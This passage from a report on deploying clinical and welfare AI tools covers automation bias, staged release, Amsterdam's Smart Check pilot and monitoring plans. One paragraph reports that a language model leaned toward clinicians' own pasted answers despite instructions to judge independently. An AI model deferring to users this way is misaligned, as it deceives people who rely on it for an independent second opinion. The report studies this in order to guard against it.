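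Later experiments show that an early judgement offers limited protection because people may change it after seeing the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge three mock criminal cases with help from a supposed AI, which was wrong about one of them. In that case, 66% of those who judged first reached the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment, their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result.

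In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt. For most of those who went wrong, the bad advice had made a clear case seem doubtful.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography readers made their own decision before seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the tool is wrong.

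With language models, whether clinicians see the advice before or after forming their own opinion seems to matter less for average accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 US clinicians between the two orders. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% clinicians achieved with conventional resources. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial provides little evidence on whether clinicians would resist wrong advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar gains from both orders in a group of 11 physicians. Those who made their own diagnosis first ended up agreeing with the AI more than those who used it throughout.

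Everett and colleagues also noticed that when clinicians pasted in their own answers, the model appeared to lean towards them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this effect. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down their own answer first and leave it out of the prompt.

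The best reason for users to decide before seeing the tool's advice may be the record this leaves. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of thyroid imaging, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, which it could not do from the final decisions alone.

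Asking users to record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice does not suit every tool. An alert is often what prompts a nurse to think about the patient, so there may be no earlier judgement to record. A hospital could ask nurses to note their level of concern on routine rounds before the score appears, or hide the exact score until they have examined the patient. Both options take time and should not delay an urgent response.

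### A programme the evidence would support

For the deterioration score, a programme could begin with a short lesson on the label and then spend most of its time on practice cases like these:

| What the nurse sees | What is true | What the case teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.22; the patient is comfortable | A loose sensor gave a false pulse | Check the inputs behind an alert |
| Score 0.04; the patient is grey and confused | The patient is deteriorating | Act without waiting for an alert |
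| Score 0.15; the patient looks fairly well | A repeat blood pressure is falling | Do not dismiss an alert at a glance |
| Score 0.03, unchanged for three hours | The data feed has stopped | Stop using the score and report it |

The training cases should include a correct alert, because a course made up entirely of errors could teach nurses to reject all of the tool's advice. After each case, the trainer should explain what evidence would have shown whether the advice was right. If the tool is a language model, the cases should also include confident advice that cites a test nobody performed.

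The hospital should judge the course by how often people reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones in new cases. Attendance records may help it meet a legal duty of AI literacy, but all 44 physicians in Qazi's first trial had attended 20 hours of training and were still vulnerable to wrong advice. There is no good evidence on how long the course should be. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop of only two hours changed how middle-school pupils worked with a language model, at least in the short term.

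Staff will also need feedback once the tool is live, because their own cases can mislead them in the way Vinas and colleagues demonstrated. The hospital can pool results across the ward and show nurses how many patients deteriorated without an alert and how many alerts were false. One way to deliver this feedback is through coaching like that given to clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya.

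Staff should get refresher training after any update that changes the tool's errors, such as a new model version, threshold or data source. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, found that people's trust in an automated aid depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. Nurses who learned on version 2.1 of the deterioration score could likewise bring old habits to version 3. A refresher would explain what has changed and repeat the practice with errors from the new version, including some cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right. The need for refreshers is inferred from one laboratory task, and a simple test would be to give staff the same set of new cases before and after the training.

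## Releasing a tool in stages

A hospital that has labelled the deterioration score and trained its nurses still does not know whether the score will work on live data or how the nurses will respond to alerts. It can find out at lower risk by letting the tool affect only a few people at first. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar approach for language models. In high-risk uses, an organisation should first record the model's output without acting on it. Where the output will influence what users do, the organisation should release the model to a limited group and decide beforehand what would make it stop the release.

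A plan for the deterioration score might look like this, with invented durations and limits:

| Stage | Who sees the score | What the hospital measures | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 3 months | Nobody who treats patients | Missing or late scores, alerts per 1,000 patients, sensitivity, calibration | More than 2% of scores missing or late, or more than 160 alerts per 1,000 patients |
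| Pilot, 2 months | Nurses on Ward 1, with a support nurse on call | Time from alert to bedside, ignored alerts, extra work, complaints | Nurses reach fewer than 80% of flagged patients within 15 minutes, or the score delays anyone's care |
| Wider release, 6 months | Nurses on 10 of 20 wards, picked at random | Deteriorating patients whom a doctor sees within an hour, and deaths, with and without the tool | Clearly worse results on the wards with the tool |
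| Full use | Nurses on all wards | Data, alerts and response times, repeatedly | A breach of any earlier limit on these |

The hospital should set the limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that has spent years on the tool can always ask for more time.

### Silent running

In silent running, the tool scores live cases but the people handling them do not see the output. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software that does this for models that read pathology slides. At set intervals, it searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends each slide to the model and stores the result. Because the searches overlap in time, the software gives each slide a key to avoid submitting it twice. It can also attach information that arrives later. The laboratory can then measure how many eligible cases the software found, how many runs failed and how long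 the results took.

Some of the faults this reveals do not show up in tests on past records. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:00, but the record lists the result under 8:00. A retrospective test would use the result to calculate the 8:00 score, but on a live ward that score has to be calculated without it. Campanella and colleagues list this kind of fault alongside changes in the patient population and differences between research and live data systems.

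Missing inputs can be common even when the model works. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, report on software that runs imaging models inside six hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 model runs on X-ray studies of the heart's arteries failed during about six weeks in summer 2026, all because the studies contained no diagnostic images of the kind the model needed. The models were already in use, but a silent run would have exposed the same problem, which a test on a set of suitable images would have missed.

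Silent running can also catch a bad threshold, as it did for Google's mammography AI in London.

Silent running cannot show how people will react to a score, because nobody sees it. Nurses might later ignore it, misread it or use it to ration beds. A chatbot is also harder to run silently, because it produces nothing until somebody asks it a question. Singapore General Hospital used a compromise, which *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) calls silent deployment. Five nurses and five junior doctors first made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery in the usual way, then put their questions to the chatbot. They recorded whether its answers agreed with a senior physician's advice, if they had consulted one. This tests the chatbot on real questions from real users, but does not show whether they would have followed a wrong answer.

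Published silent runs are rare. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this phase has received less attention than developing algorithms or formally evaluating them in the clinic. Campanella and colleagues cite the review's count of 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. The only one they could identify that involved a model for reading routinely stained pathology slides was their own. Hospitals may run tools silently without publishing anything. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance on silent trials, calls for these trials to become mandatory.

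A mandatory silent run could still include too few patients to be informative. *The silent trial* lists what a hospital needs, including enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a clinician willing to champion the project. A three-month run on Ward 1 would include about 500 patients, of whom 25 would deteriorate. If the tool flagged 20 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. A run of this size is enough to notice a broken data feed but not to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. Since silent running adds no work for the nurses, the hospital might as well run the tool silently on all 20 wards.

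### A small pilot

The pilot is the first stage in which the tool's output can change a decision. It tests whether people can use the tool at all, so somebody should watch them use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that staff who observed clinicians during an introductory period at Penda Health's Kenyan clinics found that many were working on slow systems, so the advice did not reach them in near-real time. Earlier testing had missed this problem. Clinicians' feedback also led the team to adjust when the tool raised alerts.

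A pilot is a poor test of safety or benefit. Its users are often enthusiasts who can easily get help, and rare harms will probably not occur in a small group. If none of 300 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Ward 1 would have about 17 deteriorations in two months, far too few to tell whether the alerts improved outcomes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

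Outside health care, the best-documented pilot is Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications in Amsterdam. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which also published its own analysis of the model.

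Amsterdam's caseworkers review every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first selection, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The model computed a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age.

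The city trained the first model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, people without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

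Which group the model treated worse depended on the measure. By Lighthouse's figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But of the applicants it flagged, about 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities that had deserved investigation and to applications from people with non-Western nationalities that had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model could learn between errors and characteristics common among migrants. Afterwards the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities had almost vanished, and in internal tests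 the model's accuracy was 20% above the caseworkers'. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, the city promised the public more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations.

The pilot took place in spring and summer 2023, although accounts differ on the exact dates. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time its flags could lead to real investigations. Lighthouse reports three results that the tests on past data had not predicted:

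- The model increased the number of investigations.
- It was hardly better than the old procedure at finding applications that deserved one.
- The bias had reversed. Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse blames the excess flags on a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Raising the threshold would have been easy, and a silent run on incoming applications could have shown that this was needed, because flags can be counted without investigating anyone. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Checking for it in a silent run would have required investigators to review the flagged cases again, as they had for the first model. The published accounts describe no such run of the corrected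 model before the pilot.

The city could have found another fault without a pilot. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was already more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and the correction widened the gap. The city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, leaving no human choices from the same period to compare it with. Lighthouse also relied on totals that the city had calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier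 results.

The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. A pilot of this size could therefore find a worrying difference without establishing that it wasn't due to chance.

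The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, recommended ending the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had recommended the same more than a year before the pilot. Its objections had persuaded the team to drop age and other variables, but not to end the project. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed the following April.

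Stopping was defensible, since the promised benefits were in doubt and wrong flags exposed people to intrusive investigations. But certainty is a bad standard for other pilots, because no pilot of any size can prove that a model does not discriminate at all. A city could decide in advance how large a gap between groups it will tolerate and how many cases it needs to measure it. It should apply the same limit to the old procedure, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, announced a trial that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to see how far bias affected enforcement.

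### Wider release with a comparison group

Amsterdam could have randomly assigned half of its applications to caseworkers and half to the model, and compared the two over the same weeks. A wider release lets a deployer make this comparison on a scale large enough to measure both benefits and moderate harms. Few developers of medical AI have published this kind of evidence. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to registered prospective trials, and that only three devices had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) reports positive primary results in 70 of 86 trials. That figure may overstate how often these tools succeed, because developers can choose which tools to trial and may not publish disappointing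 results.

**Assignment by case** uses a lottery to decide which patients or applications the tool will assess. It suits welfare screening, where a single decision determines whether to investigate an application. It causes problems on a hospital ward, because the same nurse would care for patients with and without alerts. A nurse used to the tool might assume that a patient with no alert was safe, when the tool was not assessing that patient. The comparison patients could then be worse off than before the tool was introduced.

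**Assignment by user** gives the tool to randomly chosen staff. Penda did this with its clinicians, and ran the tool silently for the others to record the advice it would have given. The design works best when one person handles a case from start to finish. Hospital patients pass from nurse to nurse, so a patient whose day nurse doesn't get alerts may have a night nurse who does.

Users also talk to one another, so the tool can affect patients in the comparison group. Suppose a doctor sees 80% of deteriorating patients within an hour when nurses have the tool, and 60% when they do not. If nurses with alerts warn their colleagues, and a quarter of the comparison patients benefit, the comparison group's figure rises to 65% and the measured gain shrinks from 20 points to 15. The number of patients needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the hospital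 would need nearly 80% more patients. This effect can also hide harm. If the tool teaches nurses to stop checking patients who have low scores, and their colleagues copy them, care gets worse in both groups.

**Assignment by site** avoids most of this by giving the tool to whole wards, hospitals or offices. The price is statistical. Patients on one ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes resemble one another and each extra patient adds less information. The usual correction is

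design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients measured at each site and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same site. With 50 deteriorating patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is about 2. The hospital would need twice as many patients as it would if it could assign them individually without leakage. With only two or three wards, no number of patients would be enough, because one good ward manager could account for the whole difference.

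**Staggered start dates** give every site the tool eventually, in random order. Two wards might start in January, two more in February, and so on, with the waiting wards as the comparison. This is often the easiest design for staff to accept, and it suits a hospital that can train only a few wards at a time. However, results with the tool come mostly from later months than results without it. If flu fills the wards in January and has gone by April, the tool will appear to have helped. To allow for such trends, the analysis has to compare wards within the same month, which is impossible once every ward has started.

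For the deterioration score, assignment by ward or staggered start dates would be the sensible choice.

### Full use, and going back to silence

Some faults appear only when everyone uses the tool. An error that affects one patient in 5,000 will probably go unnoticed in a pilot, and 20 wards may produce more calls than a hospital's doctors can answer, even if 10 did not. By this stage there is usually no comparison group left, unless the deployer permanently keeps a small one to measure accuracy.

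The evidence from each stage covers one version of the tool in one setting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes that providers release new versions of language models and organisations change their prompts and documents. Even an unchanged model can behave differently on another computer. Kadoury and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. They now send each model to a new hospital with 10 benchmark examinations, so the hospital can check that it gets the same predictions before going further.

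In PACS-AI, each model must run silently before clinicians see any results, and it can return to silent running later. Once the model is in use, the platform tracks its calibration and any gaps in performance between groups of patients. If one of these measures crosses its limit, the team tests the model silently again and, if that does not fix the problem, rolls it back. This approach keeps the model scoring live cases, which gives the team evidence about what went wrong that it would lose by switching the model off. If the fault could hurt patients, though, the hospital should hide the output while it investigates.

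Kadoury and colleagues describe this as policy and do not report a breach, so it is not known how well it works when one occurs. Its effectiveness also depends heavily on the measure that triggers it. The platform also compares clinicians' approval ratings with a review threshold, but over 13 weeks in Montreal those ratings covered only 14.9% of reports. Clinicians were more likely to review cases that the model had flagged or where they disagreed with it, so a fall in approval could reflect a change in who was rating rather than a worse model.

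### The cost of waiting

The plan for the deterioration score takes 11 months, and half the wards go without the tool for six of those months as a comparison group. If every ward is like Ward 1, ten comparison wards would treat 10,000 patients in that time, of whom 500 would deteriorate. If the tool also raises the share of deteriorating patients seen within an hour from 60% to 80%, about 100 of those 500 would wait longer than an hour because their ward did not have the tool.

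That is a real drawback, but nobody knows at the start whether the tool helps. If it delays care instead, the comparison spares half the patients and lets the hospital detect the harm before extending the tool to them. An improvement as large as 20 points would also become clear within two or three months, so the plan should allow the hospital to end the comparison early for success as well as failure. Staggered start dates reduce the drawback further. If the hospital needs six months to train everyone anyway, choosing the order of the wards at random adds almost no delay.

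Staging also takes money and staff. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, though most of that probably went towards building the model rather than running the pilot. Smaller organisations may be unable to afford every stage. Shared software such as STEP could reduce the engineering work, but each hospital still has to connect it to its own records.

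The length of each stage should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the deployer could undo it. A tool that suggests the order in which staff read routine messages may need only a few weeks of silent running and a short pilot. The case for a comparison group is much stronger for a tool that can trigger a fraud investigation or delay intensive care. If a deployer has to cut back, silent running is a poor choice of stage to shorten, since it exposes nobody to the tool's advice and can find some of the simplest faults.

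## What to monitor after release, and who monitors it

Once the deterioration score is running on all 20 wards, the people who watched over the pilot will probably move on to other projects, but somebody still has to notice if the score stops working. At many hospitals this job has had no clear owner. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports that most of the institutions and research groups interviewed used improvised methods. One senior informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital had then started with one check a year.

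Another interviewee described putting a tool into use and later checking whether its overall performance matched the published figures. Such a check could easily have missed the decline in Kopanitsa's deterioration tool, because the tool's AUROC fell only slightly.

### Stanford's framework

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, uses a framework that ties each measurement to an action. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into three parts. System integrity concerns whether the tool runs properly, including its uptime, errors and the unintended effects of changes to other hospital software. Performance concerns whether the output stays accurate as changes in medical practice alter the input data. Impact concerns whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients.

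The monitoring plan for each tool states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The last item matters because someone who sees on a dashboard that 6% of scores arrived late needs to know whether to phone the laboratory or switch off the score.

One of Stanford's tools looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, in which arteries in the limbs become clogged. *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025) describes how it has worked since it went live in May 2025. The model picks out patients who are likely to have the disease, and the clinic asks them about symptoms, online or at a visit. If they have any, the clinic notifies their primary care doctor, who can refer them to a vascular clinic for a blood-flow test. A patient whom the model correctly identifies still won't get the test if any of the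 later steps fails.

Something like this seems to have happened. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the Stanford paper, a review of the tool's impact found some process measures below their required thresholds. Staff changed the workflow, and the rate of diagnostic workups improved. The same summary mentions monitoring plans for 12 tools, including a language model that screens inpatients for hospice care. Stanford expanded that model's use after a review of all three parts.

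The problem with the artery-disease tool was what people did after the model gave its output, so no measure of the model's accuracy would have revealed it. This is a good argument for monitoring impact, but it is weaker evidence for the framework as a whole, because Keyes and colleagues offer practical guidance from their own hospital and do not compare it with hospitals that monitor differently.

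A plan also needs someone with the authority to enforce it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, says that senior executives sit on the governance committees instead of delegating the work.

### What practitioners told NIST

The six categories in NIST's report are broader than Stanford's three parts. NIST's operational monitoring roughly matches Stanford's system integrity, and its functionality monitoring matches Stanford's performance. Stanford's third part, impact, overlaps with NIST's human factors (how people interact with a system) and large-scale impacts (wide downstream effects). Stanford has no separate part for NIST's other two categories, security and compliance.

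Rao and colleagues collected views from about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies at three workshops in 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. Practitioners had trouble with the basics. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another did not know what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly, a gap that Stanford's prescribed actions should fill.

Other barriers arose from the division between developers and deployers. Participants complained that they could not see how outside companies' applications used their data, and that vendors released new features faster than participants could arrange to monitor them. Activity logs could help, but they may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues also list competitive pressure, administrative burden, cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified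 staff as barriers.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. The report does not measure how common any of these barriers is, but staff at a hospital with a conventional risk score would probably recognise most of them.

### Which signals arrive first

The measurements that say most about whether a tool works tend to arrive last. For the deterioration score, the order would be roughly this:

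| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs and delays | Minutes | A broken data feed or a slower laboratory | Some missing values barely affect the score |
| Spread of scores and alert rate | Days | New equipment, different patients or a wrong threshold | A flu season can raise the alert rate while the tool works well |
| User responses | Days to weeks | Alerts that nurses cannot use or do not believe | Nurses may dismiss correct alerts and follow wrong ones |
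| Confirmed outcomes | Days for one patient, months for enough of them | Missed cases and wrong risk estimates | Good care after an alert can prevent the predicted transfer |
| Effects on people | Months to years | Whether patients are better off | Other changes in care may be responsible |

Kopanitsa examined whether missing and late data give useful early warning of changes in a tool's performance. The study recorded which inputs were missing when the tool made a prediction and how late the data were, and used confirmed outcomes to calculate the AUROC and calibration slope for each month's predictions. Regression models estimated how closely falls in the slope were associated with changes in the data feed and in the patients. Other models related missing and late data to performance one or two periods later.

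| Tool | Wait for confirmed outcome | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 1–3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Imaging | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

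Data feed problems were associated with worse calibration in all four tools. On a standardised scale where zero means no association, the association between missing inputs and calibration ranged from −0.42 for the deterioration tool to −0.21 for the imaging tool. For changes in patient demographics, it was never stronger than −0.06. Late data was also clearly associated with worse calibration in every tool except the outpatient one. In the deterioration and sepsis tools, the patients had changed relatively little, but recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes were increasingly missing from the inputs.

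Calibration usually declined before AUROC. In the first three months after release, the average calibration slope was 0.08 lower than in validation, and the average AUROC was 0.01 lower. But the imaging tool lost 0.03 of AUROC in its first six months, more than any other tool, while its slope was still compatible with 1. A hospital should therefore track both measures.

User responses gave little warning of calibration problems. In the two tools that logged alert acknowledgements and overrides, their association with calibration was weak enough to be chance. Nurses see one patient at a time, so they would be unlikely to notice that risks of 20% had become risks of 15%. Users' comments can still help explain a problem. In PACS-AI, the imaging platform described by Kadoury and colleagues, a negative rating opens a short questionnaire about the reason.

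Kopanitsa concludes that missing inputs and delays appeared before or alongside the decline. If they appeared alongside it, tracking them saves the hospital only the wait for outcomes, which is a few days for the deterioration tool and up to two months for the outpatient one. The statistical evidence is also thin, with at most 96 monthly observations from four tools followed for up to 24 months. Two things that both get worse over time will look related even if neither causes the other. The main model allowed for a steady trend, but other changes could have happened in the same months.

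Even so, checking for missing inputs is cheap, and a broken feed needs repair whether or not it has affected accuracy yet.

### Early signals in radiology

Imaging tools depend more on scanners than on a nurse's notes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, advises users to expect a tool's performance to decline as equipment, imaging protocols, software and patients change, even if the tool itself stays the same. The societies want each institution to oversee performance continually through its own AI governance process.

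Monitoring can detect some of these changes before anyone confirms a diagnosis. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes earlier research on this, including a system called CheXstray. The system compares recent examinations with a reference set and produces a single measure of drift. It uses the information stored with each image, the tool's predicted probabilities and a numerical summary of the image.

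In a May 2026 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) proposed using its Ensemble Monitoring Model to assess how uncertain a radiology tool's prediction is for each scan. Its developers applied it to tools that detect brain bleeds. Radiologists can then look more carefully at doubtful results without waiting for a confirmed outcome. However, the models in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they were trained on similar scans. Stanford HAI also reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

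### A one-page plan for the deterioration score

The plan below follows Stanford's pattern. It assumes that all 20 wards resemble Ward 1, so the hospital treats about 770 patients a week and 10,000 a quarter. The limits are invented, and a real hospital should base its own on its silent run.

| Measure | Limit | How often | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score updates | No new score for two hours | Every 10 minutes, automatically | On-call IT engineer | Hide the score, tell the wards, repair the feed |
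| Missing or late scores | More than 2% in a day | Daily | IT lead | Trace the cause and report it to the data scientist |
| Missing inputs | Any input missing twice as often as in the silent run | Daily | Data scientist | Find out why and check the affected scores |
| Alert rate | Below 110 or above 160 per 1,000 patients | Weekly | Data scientist | Check the inputs, then the patient mix, then the threshold |
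| Response to alerts | Nurses reach fewer than 80% of flagged patients within 15 minutes | Weekly | Lead nurse | Ask staff why; review workload and false alarms |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity below 75%, or calibration slope below 0.85 | Quarterly | Data scientist | Test a correction silently; the clinical lead decides whether wards keep the score meanwhile |
| Fairness | Sensitivity 10 points lower in any group by age, sex or ethnicity | Yearly | Clinical lead | Review the missed cases and consider restricting use |
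| Effect on patients | Doctors see a smaller share of deteriorating patients within an hour than before release | Every six months | Clinical lead | Ask the governance committee to keep, change or withdraw the tool |
| Updates to the model, record system or laboratory equipment | Any unexplained change in scores on 200 stored cases | Before each update | IT lead | Delay the update until someone explains the change |

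Each limit is a compromise, because a stricter one would catch a decline sooner but raise more false alarms. The hospital expects 135 alerts per 1,000 patients, or about 104 a week. Chance alone would push the weekly rate outside the limits about twice a year, which the data scientist can tolerate. A quarter yields about 500 deteriorating patients, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a monthly estimate. Kopanitsa's deterioration tool would have met the calibration limit on average in its first six months and clearly failed it afterwards.

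The choice of owners follows an arrangement that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports at some organisations, where a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional share responsibility for each model. In a survey brief from the US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025), three-quarters of hospitals said that multiple entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. But if two people are responsible for the alert rate, each may assume that the other has checked it, so the plan gives each row one owner. The hospital should also name a deputy for holidays.

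### When the tool is a language model

Much of this plan works only if the model's output is a number. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads a patient's record and writes a paragraph on whether to call a cardiologist. The hospital can still count failures and delays, but it cannot calculate a calibration slope from paragraphs. Somebody has to judge whether each answer was right, but clinicians have time to read only a small sample.

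Many teams therefore use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade the answers. But the judge can change too, because its developer may update it or the hospital may revise its grading instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that the hospital regularly have the judge grade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded, and that clinicians also review new cases.

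For example, if the judge's grades matched the clinicians' on 180 of 200 fixed cases last month but match on only 160 this month, the judge has changed, because the cases and the clinicians' grades are the same. If its grades still match on 180 but it fails twice as many live answers as before, the cause is more likely to be the tool or the mix of patients. Only the fresh reviews can show whether the judge is still reliable for the current patients. If the judge also blocks answers before clinicians see them, reviewers should also sample the blocked answers, since a wrongly blocked warning could harm a patient without leaving any sign on the ward.

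The hospital's tool may also change without the hospital deciding to change it, because the developer can replace the underlying model. The purchase contract should require notice and enough time to run the new model on stored cases. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a live tool built into a record system, where the team tests engineering changes before releasing them. The team also collects user feedback and tracks technical performance and cost. The paper reports that changes based on clinicians' feedback improved quality over time. But feedback cannot reveal errors that clinicians fail to recognise, so it doesn't replace the review of random cases.

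*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and system stability while the organisations using a tool monitor its safety in clinical work. This division makes sense because each side has information the other lacks. But the paper also warns that organisations often don't share their data. A developer may see that answers have become shorter without learning that this caused a nurse to miss a warning.

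Open-ended chat tools are harder still to monitor, since staff can ask them anything. Stanford's Chat EHR lets staff ask questions about a patient's record, and Healthcare Innovation reports that the hospital noticed people repeating certain tasks and automated some of them. An automation does the same job each time, so the hospital can define a correct answer and measure how often the tool gives it. Monitoring plans largely miss staff who use AI services through personal accounts, a problem that participants also raised at the NIST workshops.

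### How common monitoring is

A study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had used their own data to check them for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias. These are the most quoted figures on hospital oversight, but they do not measure monitoring, because a hospital could have made these checks once, before release. According to the University of Minnesota, 2,425 hospitals took part in the 2023 survey behind the study. MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 of them used predictive models, and the percentages refer to those hospitals. Bielick and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe all 2,425 as users. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) wrongly presents the 61% as checks made after deployment.

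Two studies measure monitoring using 2024 data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 58.1%, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives 53.3%.

| Source and survey year | Hospitals counted | Accuracy check | Bias check | Monitoring after release |
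|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues, 2023 | 1,696 using predictive models | 61% | 44% | Not in the quoted figures |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Those using machine learning | 70.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% |
| Everson and colleagues, 2024 | 1,752 using any predictive model | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |

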